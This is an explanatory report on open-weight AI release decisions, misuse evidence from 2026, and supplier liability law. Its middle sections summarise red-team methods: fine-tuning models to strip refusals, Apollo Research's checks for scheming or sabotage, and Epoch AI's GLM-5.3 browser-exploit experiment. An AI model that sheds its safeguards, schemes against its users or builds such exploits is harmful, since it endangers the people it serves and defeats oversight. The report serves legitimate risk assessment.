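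OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b after its safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. According to the 2025 paper, the results contributed to that decision. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release caused limited net new harm.

The study is unusually informative because it tested the model an attacker could make, whereas developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the original model refused. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, a weakness that errs on the side of caution because it probably made gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was. Other weaknesses could make the study understate the risk: the training data were limited, the software tools were simple, and most tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work.

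The study also measured what OpenAI could do with the model in 2025. The published weights will stay the same, but other people's methods and tools for using them will improve, so a developer should leave a margin between its worst test result and the level it considers unacceptable. OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold, which is a good reason to let outside auditors repeat the test.

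### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Neither was among the most capable models available. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company therefore based its decision mainly on whether the two models would add material risk beyond existing open models.

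The company ran its own tests of dangerous knowledge, the ability to use it in realistic tasks, and more ordinary misuse. One set of tests paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. This catches models that refuse too much as well as those that refuse too little.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research checked whether the model would scheme or sabotage its users' work. They found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above that of existing open models, and they did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker.

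Thinking Machines also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to other open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

Four outside testers with different specialities make this process more independent than a purely internal one. But the company's account gives conclusions without scores, so a reader can't tell how close the results were. The retraining was also narrower than OpenAI's, because it aimed only to make the models comply, while OpenAI also tried to make its model better at dangerous tasks. The narrower approach may be enough for a model well behind the most capable ones, but it would be too little for a model close to them.

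Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next, or what should stop a release, and it has promised a more detailed framework. A supplier should write these rules before it sees the test results, because a team that has spent months on a model will find it easier to explain away a bad score than to cancel the launch.

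### Filtering the training data

Safeguards added to a finished model are fairly easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge remains in it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning that knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text, some using ordinary data and others using data without documents related to biological threats.

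The filter first searched for suspicious terms. The strictest version discarded every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also withstood retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens on text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

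In absolute terms the protection is modest. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost $136 at $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. They used a research collection of relatively harmless documents, whose makers spent more than $200,000 on it and related datasets and tests. A dangerous collection might require rarer expertise, but nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

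A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood every attack. Filtering seems better at removing specific facts than at changing behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text did not get consistently safer models.

The experiment was also small. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, a small fraction of what the largest models need. A more capable model might work out some of the facts filtered out of its training data. The tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, mostly with multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether filtering would stop someone from making a weapon.

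OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering may not be enough. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, they found no clear difference in biology. Filtering therefore can't replace the worst-case test, but it is still worth doing because it is one of the few protections that stay with the weights wherever they are copied.

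### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Both OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied heavily on marginal risk, and the case for doing so is strong. If an attacker can already download an equally useful model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives lawful users of its benefits. A developer that considered only absolute risk might refuse to publish a model that explains basic chemistry, even though any library has the same information.

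The risk added by publishing a model's weights has to be measured against what attackers can already use. A hosted model with the same abilities is a poor baseline because its supplier can monitor users and close accounts. The version of o3 without refusals was a worse baseline because the public couldn't use it at all. The lower scores of gpt-oss helped show that it was below OpenAI's High capability level, but not that publishing its weights added no risk.

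A deeper problem is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, for instance, later developers could compare their own models to it. If ten releases each add 5% to the risk, the total rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and after 15 releases it has more than doubled, even though every developer could truthfully say that it had added only a little.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues report uncertainty of several percentage points on some tests, enough to hide a 5% step. They warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump, and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

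Defenders of the marginal standard can reply that no developer controls what the others publish. If nine companies publish their weights, the tenth achieves little by withholding its own. This is the familiar excuse that someone else would have sold it. It is partly true, since many people need only one good model. But it depends on the others publishing, and a developer near the front may make the next step possible.

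Supporters of publishing weights can also argue that defences improve. If each release adds 5% to the total risk but better security removes 3% of the remaining risk before the next one, ten releases raise the total by only about 20%. The same argument justifies waiting, since Thinking Machines expects some models that are too risky to publish today to become less risky as defences catch up. The argument fails if models improve faster than hospitals and water companies can update their software.

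A third reply is that scoring 5% higher on a test does not mean 5% more harm. The improvement may make no practical difference if the user still lacks a laboratory, but it could matter a great deal if it removes the last obstacle. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on the company's test of practical laboratory knowledge. A small lead over rival models is less reassuring when all of them are close to expert level.

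The best solution is to keep the marginal comparison but add a fixed limit. Developers could measure each new model against the open models available on a set date and stop publishing weights when the total increase reaches, say, 25%. If each release added 5% over the previous one, the fourth would bring the total increase to about 22% and the fifth would exceed the limit. OpenAI's High level works similarly, because it refers to what novices could do rather than what competitors have published. A fixed limit can go out of date, so developers should revise it when there is evidence that defences have improved, and publish the reason.

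### What withholding weights would cost

Withholding weights also hinders safety research and outside scrutiny. Safety researchers need to look inside models to understand how they work, and much of what they know about the weakness of refusals comes from studying open-weight models. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims more thoroughly if they have the weights.

Open models help defenders too. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the winning team fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. In July 2026, users of a closed model unintentionally launched a significant cyberattack. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* recounts that guardrails prevented other closed models from helping the defenders, and that an open model helped resolve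 the incident.

Publishing weights also affects who holds economic and political power. Few governments, universities or start-ups can afford to build an advanced model. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that the rest will build on open models, adapting them to local languages and laws, and will turn to Chinese models if American companies stop publishing theirs. Open weights also keep a few companies from deciding what everyone may use AI for, and give customers an alternative if a host raises its prices or closes their account.

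Some supporters of open models also stand to gain from them. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* notes that Nvidia, which has published a manifesto for open models, benefits when many customers train and run models but none is strong enough to design its own chips. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling the products around them, which can create a new dependency. These motives are a reason to ask for evidence, though they don't refute the supporters' arguments. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open models and had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software.

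The benefits of publishing weights are strongest for models that add little danger. For riskier models, a hosted fine-tuning service can preserve some of those benefits, because customers can adapt the model while the supplier keeps the weights. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, says this approach captures most of the benefits of openness. A hosted service is less useful to a hospital that can't send its data elsewhere, or to a government that fears losing access.

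### What the attacks of autumn 2026 show

For years the debate over open weights relied mostly on predictions. By autumn 2026 there was more evidence, because open models had become good at finding security flaws.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It attributed the rise to attackers combining freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The agency did not say how many attacks involved open models and how many involved resellers. It also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving attackers any ability they would normally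 lack.

Three weeks earlier, the agency had reported a surge in the discovery of flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if attackers were mainly using AI to exploit old weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and prominent supporter of open models, had to reconsider his position that autumn. In April 2026, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert argued that open models still lagged at varied, independent work, but conceded that the security risk was more real than earlier fears. A few weeks before the end of October, he went further and wrote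 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He said that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that, more than a month after Z.AI published its weights, there was little public evidence of change.

A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his claim but said he was "nervous about it". He admitted that he should have defined "fine", since the period ahead would be turbulent and expensive. He also described an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Finding the flaw was only one step in an attack, since an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

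His reassessment is useful because he had made a claim that events could contradict. They have not shown that open models caused a disaster, but they have weakened his argument from the lack of visible change, which rested on only a month or so. Much of the known harm in fact involved hosted or closed models:

| Event | Kind of model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, September 2025 | Hosted | Attackers broke into a few organisations |
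| Influence campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026 | Hosted | Forged documents and false stories, some widely believed |
| Unintended cyberattack, July 2026 | Closed | A significant attack, with an open model helping the defence |
| ChatBIT, reported in 2024 | Open | Chinese researchers built a military intelligence tool |
| Firefox experiment, 2026 | Open | Researchers built a working attack as a test |
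| British rise in AI-assisted attacks, autumn 2026 | Both | Incidents in several sectors, with no breakdown by model |

Such a list shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent serious misuse. It doesn't show that hosted models are more dangerous, since someone who runs an open model at home leaves no record for a host to publish. If attackers can buy stolen access to a hosted model, some who used open models would have managed without them. To learn how much open models added to misuse, investigators would need to record which model each attacker used and whether the attacker had tried a hosted one first.

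The evidence so far supports the view that open models have made familiar attacks cheaper. It doesn't support claims that they have caused an unprecedented disaster or that publishing a stronger model would be harmless. It is also almost no help in assessing the risk of biological attacks, which are rarer but could do far more harm with a single success.

### Platforms, cloud companies and defenders

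After release, other companies have more influence than the developer. A platform that hosts model files can remove versions altered for harmful use and ask for identification before allowing the riskiest downloads. The UK AI Security Institute suggests ending downloads of a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected and publishing a safer replacement. The replacement will draw ordinary users away from the old version, but probably not people who prefer the old version because it is dangerous.

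The largest open models need more computing power than most people own, so most people would have to rent it from a cloud company. A company that runs an open model for paying customers is in the same position as any other host. A company that only rents out computers knows who is paying but may not know which model they run. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to deal with misuse. That is true for users who rent, but a hostile state or a well-funded gang can buy its own computers.

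The developer can still help defenders. Before publishing, it can give software makers early access so that they can find and fix flaws in their software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Afterwards, it can watch for dangerous altered versions, share warnings, and study abuse of its hosted models for signs of how people may be misusing the open ones.

In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep the abilities behind such attacks from attackers. If the British agency is right that attackers mostly use known weaknesses, the most valuable help may be something as mundane as paying for a small hospital to install overdue updates.

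### Export controls and EU law

Export controls work poorly on a file that anyone can download. The American order of June 2026 could stop access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic could switch the model off, which no company could have done with published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered the weights of some closed models but excluded published ones.

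A government could require a licence before publication. But a Just Security article on software export bans notes that developers would then have to check every user, which would end open access, and that export controls do little about misuse at home. American courts might also object. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections anyway. Khawam is more hopeful about controls at the right chokepoints. Two plausible ones are the weights before publication and the advanced chips needed to run the largest models.

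Governments can also regulate how developers prepare a model for open release without banning the release itself. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers, like developers of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach. It exempts many open models from some paperwork, but the exemption ends for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add others. The developer must notify the Commission and then, whether the weights are open or closed:

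- test the model, including with simulated attacks, and document the results;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents, report them and describe possible remedies;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against theft and tampering.

It must also keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

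Some of these duties are hard to carry out once the weights are public. The developer can report incidents that others tell it about, but can't monitor private copies. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense only before they are released. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply, takes this difficulty into account. Özcan and colleagues explain that for open models it emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. The Commission may order a developer to withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious systemic risk. A developer that hosts its model could comply by switching it off, but one that has published the weights could only stop offering the file and ask others to do the same.

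## Deciding in court whether the supplier is liable

Governments can fine a supplier or order it to withdraw a product, but people whom the product helped to injure usually get compensation only if they sue. Most victims who sue suppliers accuse them of negligence, the legal term for carelessness that harms someone. American courts require proof of five elements:

1. **Duty:** the law required the supplier to take care to protect people like the victim.
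2. **Breach:** the supplier took less care than a reasonable company would have.
3. **Cause in fact:** the harm would not have happened without the supplier's conduct.
4. **Foreseeable harm:** a reasonable company would have expected harm of this general kind.
5. **Damage:** the victim suffered a loss that money can compensate.

The supplier wins if the victim fails to prove any one element. The third element is stricter than the moral test of contribution, because a court asks whether this victim would have escaped the harm if the supplier had acted differently.

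### The Texas lawsuits

On 10 December 2025, Ukrainian victims filed five lawsuits in Dallas against the chipmakers Texas Instruments, AMD and Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics. The lead case is *Dmytrivina v. Texas Instruments*. Curriden (2025) reports in *Lawsuits* that the four companies are mainly accused of selling to third parties that they knew or should have known were supplying Russia.

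FOX 4's *Texas Instruments accused of enabling Ukrainian bombing deaths* reports that the plaintiffs allege ordinary negligence, gross negligence and negligence per se. Gross negligence means ignoring an extreme risk that the company actually knew about. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law (here the export rules) counts as carelessness. Families also claim wrongful death.

Each lawsuit concerns one attack. The Kyiv Independent's *15 Ukrainians are suing US tech factories over chips* gives the dates and deaths:

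| Attack | Killed | Less than two years before the lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Dormitory in Rzhyshchiv, 22 March 2023 | 9 | No |
| Apartment building in Uman, 28 April 2023 | 23 | No |
| Kryvyi Rih, 13 June 2023 | At least 12 | No |
| Children's hospital in Kyiv, 8 July 2024 | 33 across the city | Yes |
| Playground in Kryvyi Rih, 4 April 2025 | 20 | Yes |

The last column matters because Texas normally gives victims two years to sue. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had missed this deadline, and the dates make that a problem for three of the five cases. The plaintiffs replied that war suspends the deadline, and that the companies' misleading statements had kept them from learning of the wrongdoing before September 2024. That month, US Senator Blumenthal publicly accused American chipmakers. In *The U.S. Companies' Technology Fueling the Russian War Machine* (2024), he told a hearing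 that the missile that hit the hospital could not have worked without technology from AMD, Intel, Texas Instruments and a fourth company, Analog Devices.

The defendants moved the cases to federal court, where Judge Sidney Fitzwater heard them together. The plaintiffs objected at first but dropped their objection in February 2026. According to *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court* (Curriden, 2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer, Mikal Watts, said they had learned that the US government had told the three chipmakers their practices did not follow export law, but he declined to describe the evidence.

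The companies then asked the judge to dismiss the case, and the two sides argued over nearly every element.

The companies argued that Texas law gives them no duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes. The plaintiffs answered that courts often hold defendants liable for foreseeable harm, and compared the chipmakers to companies that fuelled opioid addiction by ignoring red flags about their buyers, as Curriden (2026) reported in *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed*. The comparison is fair regarding the red flags, but chipmakers are further removed from the harm. Their chips must pass through a foreign weapons factory and an army before injuring anyone, while a drug distributor's pills reach the addict through a pharmacy.

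Whether a supplier breached its duty depends on what a careful chip company does. At a hearing on 19 May, described in Curriden's *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer Robert Julian said that export rules require companies to know their customers and look for red flags. When the judge asked how anyone would know what ordinary care is, Julian replied, "Expert testimony and common sense." *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, gave the plaintiffs some support. It found that the three chipmakers and Analog Devices had been slow to detect certain sales of their products. Intel answers that it stopped all shipments to customers in Russia and Belarus after the war began and holds its distributors to the same rules.

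Causation was the companies' best argument. Tom Melsheimer, representing Texas Instruments, said the plaintiffs had to show that the chips in the missiles came from these manufacturers "and got there through misconduct". By that standard, the plaintiffs had to connect a particular company's chip to the weapon that hurt a particular person, which a forensic trace can sometimes do. The lawsuits said investigators had found the defendants' parts in the remains from the attacks, but the companies complained that the plaintiffs had not identified which chips were in which weapon. The plaintiffs also had to connect the chip's journey to something the company did wrong. Russia could buy many of these chips legally before 2022, so a chip from old stock would prove nothing about a company's later screening.

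Foreseeability was easier for the plaintiffs to argue, and they pointed to years of government warnings and press reports about American chips in Russian weapons. Nobody could seriously dispute that there was damage.

The companies also argued preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. They said that export control is a federal matter and that a Texas jury should not punish export violations while the president is conducting foreign policy. The plaintiffs pointed out that the federal export statute expressly leaves other legal remedies available.

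On 1 July 2026, as Curriden (2026) reported in *Judge*, Judge Fitzwater held that federal law did not bar the claims, but dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged cause in fact. This required them to allege that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in the injuries and that the harm would not have happened without it.

At this stage, the judge asks whether the complaint would justify a verdict if its factual claims were true. Neither side has had to prove anything yet, so a dismissal is not a finding that the companies were careful. No amended complaint or appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Other courts need not follow the ruling, but victims elsewhere can cite its first half against a supplier that says export law rules out their claims.

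### When better screening would have stopped 30% of the chips

Even a plaintiff who knows which chip was in the missile may be unable to prove causation. Suppose careless screening lets 100 chips reach a missile factory, and each goes into a missile that injures one person. If proper screening would have stopped 30 of the chips, the carelessness caused about 30 of the injuries, but nobody can tell which ones.

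In a civil case, a victim has to show a greater than 50% chance that better screening would have prevented the injury. Each of the 100 victims can show only a 30% chance, so all of them lose. If each injury is worth $1 million, the company pays nothing for the $30 million of harm that its poor screening caused. If proper screening would have stopped 60 chips, each victim could show a 60% chance, so all 100 would win and the company would pay $100 million for $60 million of harm.

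Victims have a weaker case if the factory can replace a missing chip. If it would have found a substitute 80% of the time, the chance that better screening would have saved a given victim is only 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.

A missile also contains parts from several companies. Suppose it needs one chip from each of four makers, no substitutes exist, and all four makers screened carelessly. If all four had screened properly, there is about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one chip would have been missing. A victim could show that the four companies together probably caused the injury, but each company could truthfully reply that its own care would have had only a 30% chance of preventing it. With the same 80% chance of a substitute for each chip, the chance that at least one would have been missing falls to about 22% (1 − 0.94⁴), so the claim against all four fails as well.

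Tracing can help because 30% is only an average. Suppose 20 of the 100 chips went through a distributor that the maker had been warned about, and proper screening would have stopped 18 of them. It would have stopped 12 of the other 80, for the same total of 30. A victim whose chip came through the suspicious distributor can show a 90% chance that screening would have prevented the injury, and should win on this element, while the other 80 victims can show only 15% and lose. A plaintiff's lawyer therefore needs the name of the distributor, which the maker usually has.

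Proportional liability would solve the arithmetic problem by awarding each victim a share of their damages equal to the probability that the supplier caused the harm. In the first example, each of the 100 victims would receive $300,000, and the company would pay $30 million in total, the amount of harm it caused. Some courts already do something like this when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. The highest court of Massachusetts accepted the approach in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). The Texas Supreme Court rejected it in *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993), so the argument is unpromising for victims suing in Texas.

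California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) is a less useful precedent. It allowed victims of a harmful drug to recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell whose pills a victim's mother had taken. With chips, the manufacturer can often be identified from a mark on the chip. The uncertainty is about whether better screening would have kept the chips from whoever misused them, and market shares don't help a court decide that.

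Proportional liability has its own drawbacks. The supplier pays 70 people whom better screening would not have helped, and the other 30 receive less than a third of their loss. The court must also estimate how well a hypothetical screening system would have worked, and each side would hire an expert to produce an estimate in its favor.

A regulator can avoid the problem by fining the company for the illegal sale, without showing that the sale injured anyone. But the fine goes to the government, and it may be too small to change a company's behaviour. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department has fined six firms since January 2025 over exports to Russia, for a total of $5.6 million. The average fine is about $930,000, which is less than 0.04% of annual revenue for a company that makes $2.6 billion a year in sales.

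Fines could also pay for compensation. The United States has a fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism that receives money from sanctions cases. A similar fund for victims of weapons containing diverted parts could pay people according to their injuries, without tracing each injury to a particular chip. The fund would still depend on regulators finding violations and imposing substantial penalties.

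### A supplier accused of watching its devices in use

In August 2026, seven weeks after the Supreme Court closed off one legal route for such cases, another group of Ukrainians sued the American company Ubiquiti in New York. Ubiquiti makes radio bridges, pairs of antennas that carry a network connection between distant points. Internet providers use them where there is no cable. DiCello Levitt's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Russian forces use the bridges to connect reconnaissance drones, drone operators and commanders who hunt civilians near the front.

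The plaintiffs say Ubiquiti's exports to Russia rose by more than 60% after the 2022 invasion, when they should have been zero, and that smugglers in Turkey, Czechia and Kazakhstan later took over the route. They estimate that more than 100,000 banned devices got through. They also say that tens of thousands of devices contacted Ubiquiti's servers for software updates, so the company knew its products were operating in Russia and occupied Ukraine.

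If that is true, Ubiquiti is more like a company that hosts an AI model than like a chipmaker, because it could see its devices after the sale and perhaps switch them off. The complaint calls the lack of a kill switch a design defect and asks the court to order one, along with a whitelist that would let only approved devices work in the area. It cites SpaceX, which in February 2026 deactivated Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using. A kill switch would have been less effective against soldiers who never updated their devices, but it would probably have stopped some of them.

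The main claim is negligent entrustment, which applies when someone hands a dangerous thing to a person they should know is likely to misuse it, for example by lending a car to a drunk driver. The plaintiffs argue that the duty extends through a chain of buyers when the supplier can expect buyers to pass the product on.

The plaintiffs suing Ubiquiti still have to prove causation. One of them, Diana Kovalenko, lost her husband when a drone dropped a bomb through their windshield in Kherson in September 2024. She will have to connect Ubiquiti's network to that attack, and Ubiquiti can argue that the drone's crew would have carried it out with other radios. The plaintiffs argue in their complaint that Ubiquiti's equipment was a substantial factor in the whole campaign. This argument doesn't require them to identify a specific antenna, but it may face the same objection that defeated the Texas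 plaintiffs.

Amir (2026), in *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families*, reported a week after the filing that Ubiquiti had not responded and that no American or EU authority had charged it with a violation related to Ukraine. He suggests that the company could deny any duty to police re-exports. Ubiquiti has said that it cannot see where or how much network operators buy from its distributors. This could be true even if it has the alleged update data, which would show where a device was but not who had bought it.

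### Aiding and abetting

A victim can also accuse a supplier of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong. This claim depends less on whether the harm would have happened anyway and more on what the supplier knew and did. The US Supreme Court has ruled for companies in three such cases since 2023, each under a different law.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. A victim's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an American antiterrorism law, saying the companies knew the group was using their platforms and did too little to stop it. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the family had no valid claim. According to Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023), the Court held that the law requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation"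 in another's wrong, and that the defendant must have aided the particular attack that injured the plaintiffs.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the Court worried that under a looser test, "ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods". The platforms had treated Islamic State like any other user. The justices left open the possibility that a company could be liable if it provides its services in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group would itself be culpable.

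*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is closer to the trade in components. Mexico sued American gunmakers because their guns were reaching drug cartels through dishonest dealers. A federal law protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, but not if the maker knowingly broke a gun-sale law and that violation caused the harm. Mexico argued that this exception applied because the makers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

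The Court unanimously disagreed. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, and the makers mostly sold to wholesalers, who then supplied the dealers. Knowing that some unidentified dealers break the law, and failing to supervise them more strictly, did not amount to taking part in their crimes. Because Mexico's complaint did not plausibly allege aiding and abetting, the protective law barred the suit. The Court did not decide whether the link between the makers and the violence in Mexico was too remote.

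Chipmakers have no comparable law protecting them, but the reasoning about middlemen would help them against a similar accusation. It would help less if a chipmaker kept shipping to a specific distributor it knew was supplying a missile factory. The Ubiquiti plaintiffs make this kind of allegation, saying the company kept supplying a Czech distributor that journalists had exposed in January 2026.

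In the third case, *Cisco v. Doe*, members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China persecutes, said Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped the authorities find them. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets federal courts hear certain claims by foreigners over violations of international law. One of them also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act.

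On 23 June 2026, the Court ruled by six votes to three that judges cannot create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, so nobody can sue under it for aiding and abetting. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains that the statute now covers only three wrongs recognised in the 18th century: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. The Court also held that the torture law does not allow claims for aiding and abetting, because its text does not mention them. Two of the three dissenters agreed with that part, so the vote was eight to one.

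Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) reports that the majority left the decision to create such liability to Congress, which it held is better placed to weigh the effects on foreign policy. The majority did not find that Cisco had behaved properly. Mayer Brown expects the ruling to end most Alien Tort Statute cases against companies, since nearly all of them allege aiding and abetting.

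None of the three cases abolished claims under state law. The Ubiquiti plaintiffs rely on New York's version of aiding and abetting, which requires that the supplier gave substantial assistance and either knew of the wrong or deliberately avoided knowing.

### The conviction of Frans van Anraat

Criminal courts have punished a supplier, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat, for helping a foreign army. In the 1980s he sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical with ordinary uses in the textile industry. Iraq used it to make mustard gas, which it dropped on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians.

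In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An appeals court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it by six months in 2009 because the case had taken too long. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide, since the evidence did not show that he knew of the Iraqi leaders' genocidal intent.

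Van Anraat said he had thought the chemical was for textiles, but the appeals court did not believe him. It found that he had knowingly accepted a considerable chance that Iraq would turn the chemical into mustard gas and use it in the war, and he could be liable without having wanted the attacks.

His case differs from the Texas cases in what he knew and whom he supplied. He dealt directly with the Iraqi government's buyers, sent them huge quantities of a chemical well known as an ingredient of mustard gas, and kept sending it while the world's press reported gas attacks. A chipmaker selling through distributors may know only that some of its products end up in missiles.

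Criminal and civil cases also treat causation differently. Under Dutch criminal law, an accomplice's help must have promoted the crime or made it easier, but need not have been indispensable, so Van Anraat could not escape conviction by arguing that Iraq would have found another chemical dealer. The drawback for victims is that prosecutors decide whether to bring a criminal case and must prove it to a much higher standard than a civil plaintiff does.

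### When the part works as designed

A company that makes a sound component is usually not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of American law that courts often follow, holds the component maker liable in two cases. In the first, the component itself was defective and caused the harm. In the second, the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

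The rule exists because a maker of standard motors would otherwise have to become an expert in every fan, wheelchair and drone that uses one. The company that designs the final product knows more about how the parts work together, so it bears the responsibility.

The rule protects a chipmaker well against the claim that its chip was badly designed. A chip that guides a missile accurately works as it should, and the missile isn't defective either. But the rule is not a defense to a claim of careless selling, since a seller can negligently entrust a car with no defects to a drunk person. This is why the Texas plaintiffs challenged the companies' screening of buyers and distributors.

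The rule suits AI models less well. A motor has a data sheet that gives its speed and power, so a buyer can test whether it is sound. A general-purpose model has no complete specification, and the company that builds it into a product may be unable to find a dangerous behaviour before a user does. The rule is based on the assumption that the builder of the final product understands the risks best. But a model's developer may know more about its weaknesses, while the builder may know more about how customers will use it.

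The idea that a supplier's part in the product ends at delivery also fits hosted models poorly. A developer that helps a customer adapt its model, changes it every few months and runs it for each request is much more involved than the maker of a motor, and a court might call this substantial participation. The developer of a downloaded model, who may never learn that the product exists, has a much better claim to protection from liability, unless the model itself was defective when published.

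In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a court considered how the rule applies to a language model. A Florida mother had sued after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot and killed himself. The judge let her proceed against Google as a component maker because she alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegation was true.

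### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products, but they left it unclear whether software counts as a product.

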